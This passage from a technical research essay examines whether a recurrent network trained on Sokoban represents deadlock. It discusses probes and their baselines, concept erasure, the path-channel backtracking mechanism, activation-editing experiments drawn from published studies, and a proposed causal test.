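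The size of that subset also shows how much of the board the network would have to take into account. A box on a dead square forms a subset of one, while the hardest deadlocks involve all four boxes. The researcher should report recall for each size and each kind of deadlock. Precision can't be split this way, because false alarms occur on solvable positions, which have no deadlock to classify. With 100 examples of one kind, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the researcher may need to build extra positions by hand for the rarest kinds.

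A probe for single boxes should also take activations from the squares around the box as input, because *Path Channels* found that many channels store information at a fixed offset, for example one square above the place it refers to. For 95 of the 96 channels, the offset is at most one square in each direction, so a 3×3 patch centered on the box covers it.

The timing of the probe also matters because signals take several ticks to cross the board, and the network may not yet represent a distant deadlock when it first receives the position. Probing after every tick, and again after a few thinking steps, would allow for this delay while the board stays the same.

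### Baselines on the raw board

The probe needs a baseline that sees only the board, since a corner deadlock is visible in a small patch. A linear baseline isn't strong enough, because it can't even recognise corners reliably. Suppose it sees whether there is a wall above, below, to the left or to the right of an unplaced box. It adds a weight for each wall (u, d, l and r) to a constant b and predicts "deadlocked" if the total is positive. To recognise the top-left and bottom-right corners, it needs

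b + u + l > 0 and b + d + r > 0

A box between two opposite walls may still be able to move along a corridor. To leave such boxes alone, the baseline also needs

b + u + d < 0 and b + l + r < 0

Adding the first pair of conditions gives 2b + u + d + l + r > 0, but adding the second pair gives 2b + u + d + l + r < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both.

A linear probe on the network's activations could therefore easily beat this baseline if the network had a feature for "corner". Better baselines would include a small non-linear network trained on increasingly large patches of the raw board, and a classifier given the results of the dead-square and freeze tests. Running the same linear probe on a DRC with random weights would also help, because even an untrained network combines neighbouring squares non-linearly. If the probe on the trained network beats all of these on deadlocks that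 the quick tests miss, it is probably using something the agent learned.

### A high score from value alone

Comparing a probe with strong board-based baselines doesn't rule out the possibility that it detects low value rather than deadlock. Suppose a probe uses only the critic's output and classifies every position below a certain value as deadlocked. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how it might perform on an ordinary sample of 10,000 positions and on 500 matched pairs.

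| Positions | Called deadlocked | Called solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample: deadlocked | 950 | 50 |
| Ordinary sample: solvable, agent usually wins | 20 | 8,780 |
| Ordinary sample: solvable, agent always fails | 160 | 40 |
| Matched pairs: deadlocked | 350 | 150 |
| Matched pairs: solvable | 350 | 150 |

On the ordinary sample, the probe classifies 97.7% of positions correctly. Its precision is 950 / 1,130 = 84% and its recall is 95%, which gives an F1 of 0.89. But it also mislabels as deadlocked 80% of the solvable positions that the agent fails to solve. There are too few of these to lower the overall score much, so a high score alone is not good evidence that the network represents deadlock.

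Each matched pair contains a deadlocked position and a solvable one with the same value, so the probe gives both the same answer and is right exactly half the time. F1 is a poor measure here because calling every position deadlocked would score 0.67, higher than the probe's 0.58. A clearer measure is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the deadlocked position the higher score. Guessing would give 50%, and with 500 pairs, a result above about 55% would be unlikely to come from chance.

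A separate classifier given only the value, the number of boxes placed and the number of steps played would show whether the pairs are well matched. The difficulty of the solvable positions should be measured by the agent's success rate rather than a solver's effort, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that the number of positions a standard search program examines doesn't correlate with how much thinking time their agent needs.

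Baghal's generator could supply further pairs. Of 50,000 generated levels, about 11,300 were unsolvable, and removing one wall made about 10,700 of these solvable. Each solvable version forms a pair with its original, and no moves have been played in either. But the solvable level would always have one fewer wall, so a probe could tell the two apart by counting walls. To prevent this, the researcher could replace the original in each pair with a copy that has a different wall removed and is still unsolvable. These pairs would still need to be matched on value. They would also be a separate test from deadlocks that arise during play, because the agent has never trained on levels that are unsolvable from the start.

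### Control tasks and concept erasure

A probe can also succeed by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, in work on language models. In their *control tasks*, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

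A control task for Sokoban could use the 3×3 patch around a box in place of a word. Each distinct patch would get a random label, "deadlocked" or "solvable", in the same proportions as the real labels. If a probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones (low selectivity), its success on the real labels could come from memorising bad patches. That would be a reason to use a smaller probe or more varied levels.

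Besides memorising, a probe may learn to rely on value, which predicts deadlock well in ordinary positions, and ignore a weaker deadlock signal. It would then do no better than chance on matched pairs even though the network contains the signal. One solution is to train on matched pairs too. Another is *concept erasure*, which removes chosen information, in this case value, from the activations before they reach the probe.

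For the critic's output v, a single subtraction is enough to remove every linear trace. Let g be the list of activations and c the list of their covariances with v, measured over many positions. The erased activations are

g′ = g − ((c · g) / (c · c)) c

The covariance of g′ with v is c − ((c · c) / (c · c)) c = 0, so on those positions no linear probe can predict v from g′ better than always guessing the average of v. The researcher would train the deadlock probe on g′ and test it on new matched pairs.

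Even after erasure, a linear probe might still tell whether v is above or below a cut-off, which is all that the value-only probe in the table needs. The researcher should test for this and, if necessary, erase that yes-or-no label in the same way.

If the critic uses a deadlock signal to lower its estimate, that signal will covary with v, and erasure will also remove part of it. A probe that fails after erasure therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a deadlock signal. The researcher would need to compare it with a probe trained on matched pairs without erasure.

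## Tracing how the network drops a plan that cannot work

A probe can read a property from a network's activations, but it doesn't show how the network computed it. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network's weights to see how one activation produces the next. They found that when a planned route for a box runs into a wall, the network can erase that route and build another, which comes close to detecting deadlock.

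### How a route grows

If the box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A route is a string of active squares, often across several channels. For example, a route that takes a box two squares right and then one down has box-right activity at the first two squares and box-down activity at the third.

The network starts building a route from both the box and the target. The researchers merged the encoder's filters with the first layer's input filters. The merged filters cover 9×9 squares, so they can respond to a box or target up to four squares away. In the box-right channel, they activate squares to the right of a box, where it would go, and squares to the left of a target, where a box would have to come from.

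Other filters, called *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen the fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Some kernels continue a route in the same direction, while others turn it by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a route usually runs straight until something stops it.

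The kernels would overshoot if nothing stopped them. In one case the researchers analyzed, the kernels spread activity onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative contributions from the input and from channels that mark targets cancelled it. Walls also produce negative activity. The path channels can hold negative values because both factors in h = o × tanh(c) can be negative in this network.

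A box may have several push directions from the same square. *Short-term* path channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, inhibit one another, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. *Long-term* channels cover pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead and aren't part of this mutual inhibition. The network can therefore store a later push from a square while it carries out an earlier push from the same square.

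To test the competition, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one starting right and the other starting down. Both routes were about equally active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the box-right and box-down channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Either route would have worked, so suppression does not necessarily mean that the network has found a route to be impossible.

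### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels carry negative activity as well as positive. If a route ends at a wall, the backward kernel can pass the wall's negative value to the last square of the route, then back square by square towards the box.

The researchers' main example is a custom 20×20 level, four times the area of the training levels. The sketch below simplifies the layout to show only the choice that matters, and labels three squares D1, D2 and D3.

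```
box > > D1 > > > > > target
        v
        D2 > > D3 #
```

The network first extends the box's route from D1 through D2 to D3, where it meets a wall. The wall squares near D3 have negative activity, which spreads back along the route through D3 and D2 to D1. The failed direction at D1 then becomes too weak to suppress box-right, so box-right activates there. The new branch grows until it joins the chain coming back from the target, completing a correct route.

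The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, show that the network is backtracking from the failed route at step 5 and has the correct one by step 9, which is 12 ticks later.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the negative activity travels. D1, D2 and D3 are next to one another, and the wall square stays at −1. At each tick, each of the other squares adds 0.6 times the value of the square ahead of it to its own value, but no value can go above 1 or below −1.

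| Tick | D1 | D2 | D3 | Wall square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.40 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1 |

A competing direction at D1 with a strength of 0.5 would take over at tick 7. If the wall square were +1 instead of −1, D1, D2 and D3 would all stay at 1, so the route would never fade.

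The researchers made the same change in the real network, replacing the negative activations at the wall squares near D3 with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the failed route and tried to join it to the target's chain straight through the wall. In this level, at least, the network needs the negative activity to abandon the route.

### The test on 512 levels

To find out how general this is, Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the same path channel. They then made the neighbour's value positive, as before, and counted the change as a success if the planned square no longer lost activation.

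| Channels | Success rate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 | ±5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9 | ±3.3 |

If these are ordinary margins of error for a proportion, they imply roughly 195 long-term cases and 880 short-term ones, with an overall success rate of about 55%. The rates apply only to drops that followed a negative neighbour, so they don't measure what share of all abandoned plans the mechanism explains.

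The intervention does more than remove the negative signal. Suppose the neighbour is at −0.6 and the kernel multiplies it by 0.5, so that it contributes −0.3 to the planned square. Setting the neighbour to zero would remove that contribution, but setting it to +0.6, as the intervention does, replaces it with +0.3. The extra 0.3 could offset a drop that had another cause, such as competition from another direction. Repeating the test with zeros would show how many of the successes depend on this extra positive contribution.

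The researchers expected long-term channels to do better because these hold plans for later, which the network can still revise by sending negative activity along the route. In short-term channels, they say, negative activity also serves the competition between directions and "deadlock prevention heuristics". They suggest that filtering out such cases would raise the 48.9%, but they didn't, so nobody knows how many of the failures either explanation accounts for.

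The phrase is the most direct reference to deadlock in their account of the mechanism, but they leave it largely unexplained. They don't tie it to a particular level or set of weights, or show that the agent deadlocks more often without such a heuristic. An obvious candidate is a rule against simple deadlocks, such as pushing a box against a wall that it must later leave. In the first example level, negative activity in the box-up channel at the box's square would discourage the push that causes the deadlock. The input filters reach four squares in each direction, so they could cover the wall above the box and any nearby target along it.

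A rule like this would be a habit of avoiding certain pushes, and it would no longer apply once the box was against the wall.

An exhaustive search could test the researchers' explanation of the short-term failures by determining, for each case, whether the push that the negative square discourages would make the level unsolvable. If deadlock heuristics explain many of the failures, pushes that make the level unsolvable should be more common among the failures than among the successes. Testing harmless pushes that leave a box against a wall with a reachable target would show whether the negative activity follows deadlock or just walls.

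### Detours in another network

Bush and colleagues saw similar changes of plan in their own DRC(3,3). They used their box-push probe to draw the planned routes at successive ticks, in levels they built by hand to make the routes easy to see. In one level, the network first plans to push the upper-left box down through a corridor to a target near the centre. This is the shortest route, but once the box is in the corridor, the player can't get to its left side to push it right to the target. Within the first two steps, the network switches to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

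The push into the corridor would also cut the player off from another box and its target. The researchers give this as a reason why the network drops the route, which would suggest that the network considers more than one box at a time. But the route fails even without the second box, because the player can't make the turn, so the example can't show which problem the network responded to. A better test would use a corridor where the first box could reach its target, but only by trapping the second.

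The other examples of abandoned routes mostly involve one box and a place where the player can't stand. In one, the network plans to push a box up a corridor, then drops the plan because the player couldn't get below the box at the entrance. So its route planning seems to take some account of where the player must stand, as well as where walls block the box. A fixed response to nearby walls might be enough to produce this behavior.

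Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the network found another route. When they removed a wall and opened a better route, it sometimes switched and sometimes kept its old plan. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. If so, it might also keep such a route after a push elsewhere had made the level unsolvable, though they didn't test this.

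In the examples closest to deadlock, two boxes compete for a target. In one level, the upper-left box can reach only the left-most target, so putting the lower-left box there would make the level unsolvable. For the first three ticks, the network plans to send both boxes to that target. Over the next two, it changes the lower-left box's planned target to one at the top right, which keeps the level solvable.

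The researchers take this as evidence that the network predicts the consequences of filling a target. It is stronger evidence than the corridor example that the network responds to more than one box, but the network could have changed its plan without representing the wrong choice as fatal. The unused target sends out its own backward chain, which may have reached the lower-left box and become stronger than the first route. That chain couldn't have reached the upper-left box, because no route connects that box to the unused target. The correct pairing would then emerge because it was the only one in which every chain reached a box.

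These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often the network drops a bad route or misses one. They also don't show that negative activity caused the changes. Both networks use the same basic design, which makes a shared mechanism plausible, but only *Path Channels* traced the weights.

### Dead levels with clear routes

In the position below, each box can reach a target in two pushes.

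```
#########
# $ . $ #
#   @   #
#   .   #
#########
```

The player can push the left-hand box right or the right-hand box left, and nothing blocks either route. But neither box can leave the top row, which has only one target, so the level is unsolvable.

Neither route runs into a wall, so negative activity from a wall wouldn't erase either of them. Competition between directions wouldn't erase them either, at least as the researchers describe it, because it takes place between channels at the same square. One route uses the two squares to the left of the upper target, and the other uses the two squares to the right. They meet only at the target, and neither includes a push away from it.

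The lower target's backward chains can spread through the bottom two rows without reaching a box, and negative activity from the walls might then erase them, leaving the network with an empty target and no route to it. That would be useful information, but it could also happen in a solvable level if the network failed to find a route that exists.

Moving the right-hand box down one square makes the level solvable:

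```
#########
# $ .   #
#   @ $ #
#   .   #
#########
```

The player can push this box down and then left twice to the lower target, leaving the upper target for the other box. Pushing it up instead makes the level unsolvable. The two targets are equally far from this box, so the network can't pick the safe one from this box's distances alone. It would have to account for the other box, which can use only the upper target. Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that the network can sometimes do this, but the circuit traced in *Path Channels* doesn't yet explain how.

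Even a separate route for every box and every target would not guarantee that a level is solvable. The earlier example of a closed area shows why:

```
#######
#.  $ #
#  @# #
#.  $ #
#######
```

Each box has a straight, empty path to its target on the left, so the box-left channel could hold two complete routes that don't conflict. The level is unsolvable because the player can't reach the right side of either box. To detect this, the network would have to link the box routes to the player's path. Taufeeque and colleagues found that agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, so the network might represent that the player's path is blocked. It is an open question whether that would erase the box routes.

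Bush and colleagues gave their network levels that contained no player, so no box could ever move. The network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets. In some of these levels it lost the whole plan after many steps, which the researchers can't explain. Its training included no such levels, so this is weak evidence about ordinary deadlocks, but it shows that complete box routes can appear in an unsolvable level.

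The examples differ in how much of the search has to fail. A blocked route rules out one path for one box. If every route from a box fails, that box can't reach a target by itself. A position is unsolvable only if every combination of routes and every order of pushes fails. An ordinary search program can report this once it runs out of alternatives, but it has to keep track of what it has tried.

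An earlier FAR.AI project shows how a network can do this in a simpler setting. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the project, which dates from February 2023 and led to the Sokoban research. The maze network marks dead ends with negative "paint", which spreads back to the nearest junction. The junction becomes positive if any of the paint reaching it is positive. Otherwise it becomes negative, and the negative paint keeps spreading.

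This rule combines the results of several failed branches, which a signal for "no route" must do. It works because the mazes are trees, so their paths never form loops and one branch can't affect another. In Sokoban, moving a box can open or close a route for every other box, so a mark on the map may become wrong after the next push.

The DRC could still have a similar signal for a single box. If a box is in a corner, negative activity could build up at its square in all four box-movement directions. A researcher could look for this pattern by comparing trapped boxes with solvable boxes that the agent leaves alone. The network's board-wide averages could also, in principle, combine evidence from several boxes. Neither mechanism is part of the circuit the researchers have traced.

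A plan can also be incomplete because its activity weakens over a long distance, even when no obstacle blocks the path. On a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed, although the level was solvable. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 fixed this, but multiplying them by 1.4 made the network keep a wrong route and go round in a loop without backing out.

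### A value for routes

Many planning programs use a *value function* to score possible plans and choose among them. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activations do a similar job. Obstacles reduce a route's activation, the extension kernels spread this change along the route, and the competition between directions selects the strongest option. In their slides, they more cautiously describe this as "sort of a value function".

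The comparison has limits, several of which the researchers point out. A program that searches a game tree usually gives each plan one score, whereas this network's activation can vary from square to square along the same route. The path activations also don't reflect the penalty of 0.1 for each step. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because a shorter chain takes fewer ticks to connect.

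They demonstrated this with a level that had two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and one 7. They placed both routes in the network's starting activations, each stopping two squares short of the target. Both then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and won. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. The outcome therefore depended on how a route connected to the target, not on its length.

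Ordinary reward would favour the shorter route in both cases. If this were the last box and each square took one step, the return would be about 8.5 for the 7-square route and 6.5 for the 13-square route. The path activations therefore differ from the critic's training target, although the critic may estimate a route's length by counting its active squares.

In one way, this makes path activations more relevant to deadlock than an ordinary value estimate. A route's activation depends much more on whether the route seems to connect a box to a target than on the reward for following it. This is closer to measuring solvability, but only for one route at a time. In the position with two boxes in the top row, both routes could have high activation even though the agent could never finish the level. A good route could also have low activation because the network had chosen another one.

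The activations could still contribute to a deadlock signal if a later part of the network combined them with information about unfilled targets and the player's access. A researcher could test for this by matching solvable and deadlocked positions by both value and total path-channel activation. If a probe still separated them, it would be using something beyond the amount of planned route.

### Other training runs

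Taufeeque and colleagues trained four other DRC(3,3) networks and labelled their channels automatically. They assigned a channel to a movement only if it predicted that movement with an AUC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each network had 21 to 28 channels for box movements and 6 to 8 for the agent's movements. All four had short-term and long-term channels, with two long-term channels in one network and five in each of the others.

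The automatic method is imperfect, identifying the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7% against the researchers' manual labels for the original network. But the counts and kernels were similar across all the networks, so path channels were probably not an accident of one training run.

The extension kernels also appeared in every network, and most networks showed the expected competition between directions. The researchers don't list backtracking among the results they reproduced. The other four networks probably backtrack too, since the same kernels can carry negative activity backwards, but the D1–D3 example and the 512-level test come from the original network. Repeating the test on the other networks would show whether they also use negative activity to abandon routes.

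The researchers also tracked when the competition appeared during training. They averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves (*self*) and to those of other directions (*cross*), then calculated

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This score reached +1 after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The score is +1 whenever the average self-connection is positive and the average cross-connection is negative, however small they are. At the end of training the averages were about 0.5 and −0.2, but 0.005 and −0.002 would also have given +1. The early jump therefore shows when the weights took on the right signs, but it doesn't show when the competition became strong enough to choose a route. The weights continued to grow for the rest of training.

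Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial explanation of one kind of network playing one game. Other designs, such as transformers or ResNets, might plan differently. The researchers also can't explain some of the network's choices. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different route even when the new route isn't better.

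This matters for testing deadlock because matched positions often differ by a single wall or box. The network's plan might change because of that small visual difference rather than solvability. To measure this effect, researchers would need several versions of each position, including some with small changes that don't affect solvability.

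## Changing activations to test what they do

A probe could separate deadlocked from solvable positions in every matched pair even if the network never used that information. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may not use a property that a probe can decode from an earlier one. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher changes the activations so that the probe's output changes, then checks whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

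A probe's score is a poor guide to whether changing the activations it reads will change behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 conclusion by Elazar and colleagues that probe performance isn't correlated with how much a property matters to the task. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from language models, where directions in the activations predict when a model will capitulate and flip its answer. Removing a direction whose probe scored 0.632, clearly better than chance, changed nothing. Removing one that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, but removing one that scored 0.778 cut flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three results don't establish a general threshold, but they show that a direction can predict behaviour even when removing it has no effect.

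### Two ways to edit an activation

Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights to the activations. If g is the list of 32 activations at a square and w_k is the probe's list of weights for label k, the edit is

g′ = g + s × w_k

where s is the strength, set to 1 in their main experiments. This raises the probe's score for label k by s(w_k · w_k), however high the score was before.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that lifts the score to a chosen threshold α. With activations h and probe weights p, it is

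h′ = h + (max(0, α − p · h) / (p · p)) p

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise the new score is p · h + (α − p · h) = α.

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 2), and the weights are p = (3, 4), so the score is 11. Adding p to h once gives (4, 6) and a score of 36. To reach a threshold of 30, the minimal edit adds only 0.76p, which gives (3.28, 5.04). To make the network plan "up" at a square, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four labels to zero. They report needing this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

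### Pushes that the edits failed to produce

Taufeeque and colleagues made about 24,000 edits to the agent's activations on positions from hard levels and counted how often its behaviour changed to match. Edits to the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. They seemed to fail when the new direction would cause a naive deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall that it must later leave.

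To allow for this, the researchers added a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions for a box works without causing a naive deadlock. This raised the score to 82.5%. Among published results on these networks, this comes closest to showing that something inside them works against deadlock.

However, the best-case score is also easier to pass because it allows three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate r, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − r)³. The last column of the table gives this probability, assuming three alternatives for every probe.

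| Probe behind the edit | F1 (%) | Average success (%) | Best case (%) | Three independent attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Having three attempts is enough to explain the whole rise for all four probes. The researchers' observation could still be correct. If edits always worked for safe pushes and never for deadlocking ones, the same two scores would arise when about half of the alternatives caused a deadlock and 82.5% of positions had at least one safe alternative. Because the scores fit both explanations, the evidence for resistance comes from the individual cases the researchers observed.

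The table also shows that, within one network, the next-box probe predicts better than the agent-direction probe, but edits based on the next-box probe have less effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues offer another explanation for the resistance. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, so activations at other squares still contradicted the edit, and the network may simply have malfunctioned. They also use this to explain why the agent usually returns to a better plan once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, for instance, the agent followed a route they imposed for four steps, then switched to a shorter one on the fifth.

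Exact labels would help decide between the two explanations. A researcher could exclude pushes that a wall or another box makes impossible, use exhaustive search to find which of the remaining pushes cause a deadlock, and compare the success rates of the two groups. But a lower rate for deadlocking pushes wouldn't be conclusive, because these pushes may also contradict the rest of the plan more strongly.

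The edit therefore needs to cover the rest of the route too. For a push against a wall, the researcher could build a twin level with a target further along that wall, which makes the push correct there. The researcher would let the network form its plan in the twin level, then copy the activations along the box's route into the original level. If the fatal push then succeeded as often as harmless pushes edited in the same way, contradictory activations were probably the cause. If it still failed more often, something in the network would seem to suppress the push itself.

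That resistance might come from a local rule about walls. To rule this out, the researcher would need to repeat the test with deadlocks that have no local sign, such as a push that puts a second box in a row with only one target. The agent is also still in a solvable position when it resists the edit, so this would show that the network responds to where a push leads, but not that it recognises a position that is already lost.

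### Steering between two good routes

Bush and colleagues tested whether editing activations could change the agent's play over a whole episode. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. On the short route, they added the probe's vector for NEVER at every step. On the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the required direction until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

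There were 200 levels of each type. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent routes, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent routes, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box routes, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
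| Box routes, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes succeed surprisingly often. Their success rates for agent routes varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across five probes, so some random vectors must have worked often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent down the only other route. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever produced it.

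The 200 levels of each type come from only 25 designs, each rotated or reflected into eight versions. The experiment shows that the plan guides the agent's behaviour, but because both routes lead to a solution, it doesn't test what happens when the imposed plan would cause a deadlock.

Some evidence suggests that contradictory activations elsewhere on the board can weaken an edit, as Taufeeque and colleagues suspected. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER edits, the short route stayed in the plan and success rates fell. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak. But leaving out the NEVER edits lowered success rates much less for boxes than for the agent, so the resistance may also have another cause.

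### Steering the agent past a deadlock

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues used edits to help the agent on levels it otherwise fails, which they call *Cutoff* levels. The small level below follows the same pattern.

```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @$.  $.#
#   ######
##########
```

Pushing the nearest box right puts it on a target immediately, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never get past to push the other box. The player should instead go round below the first box and push it up, walk down the corridor to place the second box, then return for the first. This takes 19 moves.

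The agent solved none of the 200 Cutoff levels without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough of them. On a similar set of levels, it solved at least half without thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. Bush and colleagues attribute this to the time the network needs to extend the player's planned path back from the far end of the corridor to the entrance.

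They then tested whether editing the agent's activations could replace the thinking time. One edit marked the target at the entrance as a square the player would step onto, without indicating what to do with the box. Another marked the first box as one to push out of the way. Both could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. The edits stopped when the first box moved, so the agent had to find the rest of the solution without help.

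In layer 2, the edit marking the player's path was highly successful, while the edit marking the box's direction did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. From these success rates, Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that it updates box routes in layer 3. They have not traced the weights involved.

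This is the best causal evidence of how one of these networks avoids a deadlock. Information about where the player must walk later is enough to prevent a fatal push now. But the network could do this without representing the level as unsolvable. It only has to detect that a box would block a square the player must cross, which could also happen in a level where the player can push the box out of the way later.

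### Editing the path channels

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues used their labels for the channels to edit them directly on 10,000 moves. They counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action, so these results should be compared with the best-case probe scores. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. Editing both groups together worked 88.1% of the time.

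The agent-movement score is lower than the box score because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude cases where it was. Two other groups of channels pass the chosen action to the output, and editing them worked 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. These edits can force the next move, including one that makes the level unsolvable, but they can't show why the network usually chooses a different move, because they act after it has chosen.

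In another experiment, the researchers tested for long-term memory in the channels by replacing the state of a group of channels with what the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank memory. Replacing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while replacing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Replacing a random set of 37 path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels replaced doesn't fully explain the difference.

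The small effect of the other 37 channels isn't strong evidence that they lack a deadlock signal. A deadlock stays visible on the board, so the network could recompute the signal at every step without remembering it. The researchers say that the unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently on harder levels, and affect the action only through the short-term path channels. So if one of them carried a deadlock signal that influenced play, its effect should be visible in the planned routes.

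### A decisive experiment

No published experiment on these networks has edited a candidate deadlock signal. The main difficulty is changing that signal without also changing the network's estimate of expected reward. Overwriting the critic's final output wouldn't solve this because the policy head doesn't use that output, so the edit has to leave the value information in earlier activations unchanged.

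Let p be the weights of a deadlock probe trained on matched pairs, and u the weights of a value probe trained on the same activations. First remove from p the part that points along u:

q = p − ((p · u) / (u · u)) u

Then edit the activations along q:

h′ = h + ((α − p · h) / (q · q)) q

The deadlock score becomes exactly α, because p · q = q · q. The value score doesn't change, because u · q = 0. Swapping p and u gives the reverse edit, which changes the value score but not the deadlock score.

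The experiment would then have four steps:

1. In solvable positions, raise the deadlock score to the level of the deadlocked partner, with the value score fixed.
2. In the deadlocked partners, lower the deadlock score to the level of the solvable position, again with the value score fixed.
3. In solvable positions, lower the value score by as much as an ordinary deadlock lowers it, with the deadlock score fixed. In ordinary deadlocks, raise it by the same amount.
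4. Repeat everything with random directions and edits of the same size.

The critic isn't linear, and the network may run more ticks after the edit, so keeping the value score fixed doesn't guarantee that the critic's output stays the same. The researcher should compare the critic's output with and without the edit, and adjust the edit until the two outputs differ by no more than, say, 0.1 points.

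The accounts of deadlock avoidance set out earlier predict different results.

| Account | Deadlock score changed, value fixed | Value changed, deadlock score fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit unsolvability signal | Agent plays as in the other half of the pair, for every kind of deadlock | Little change |
| Local rules against certain pushes | Changes only for pushes that look like familiar bad ones | Little change |
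| Failure to form a complete plan | Changes only if the edit also disrupts or restores a planned route | Little change |
| Lower value estimate only | No change | Agent plays as if the level were lost, or as if it were not |

The researcher could repeat the deadlock edit while holding the path channels at their original values for one tick, to separate an unsolvability signal from a failure to find a plan. Holding them for longer would also block a real unsolvability signal, which probably has to act through them. Comparing true deadlocks with solvable positions for which the agent never finds a plan would be more informative. If the deadlock score is as high in these positions as in true deadlocks, and lowering it has the same effect in both, the direction probably encodes the lack of a plan rather than unsolvability.

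No move can make a deadlocked position solvable again, so training may have done little to make the policy use a deadlock signal in such positions. The critic could still use the signal to predict reward. Editing the signal might then change the critic's output without changing any of the agent's moves. That would be a real effect, but the experiment above would miss it because it holds the critic's output fixed. The researcher should therefore also run the deadlock edit while letting that output change.

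A signal that helps the agent avoid deadlock has to act while the fatal push is still only planned. To test for such a signal, a researcher could train a probe to predict whether a given push would make the level unsolvable. In a Cutoff level, the researcher would give the network enough thinking steps to drop the fatal push from its plan, then remove the candidate signal. If the fatal push returned while the player's planned path through the corridor stayed intact, a conflict with that path couldn't explain the signal's effect. Adding the signal to one of two equally good pushes should make the agent choose the other.

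### How the experiment could mislead

Edits that are too strong break the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high thresholds cause random actions, and in Bush and colleagues' experiments, very weak and very strong edits both did worse than moderate ones. This is a particular problem when testing the effect of adding a deadlock signal, because an agent responding to the signal and a damaged agent might both stop making progress. Removing the signal in a deadlocked position is a better test. If an agent that was walking in circles starts pushing the remaining boxes onto the targets they can still reach, damage is an unlikely explanation.

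Even a moderate edit can create activations that the network never produces in play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often do this. In its simple example, all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre. Such a change is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. But it can activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these may produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see.

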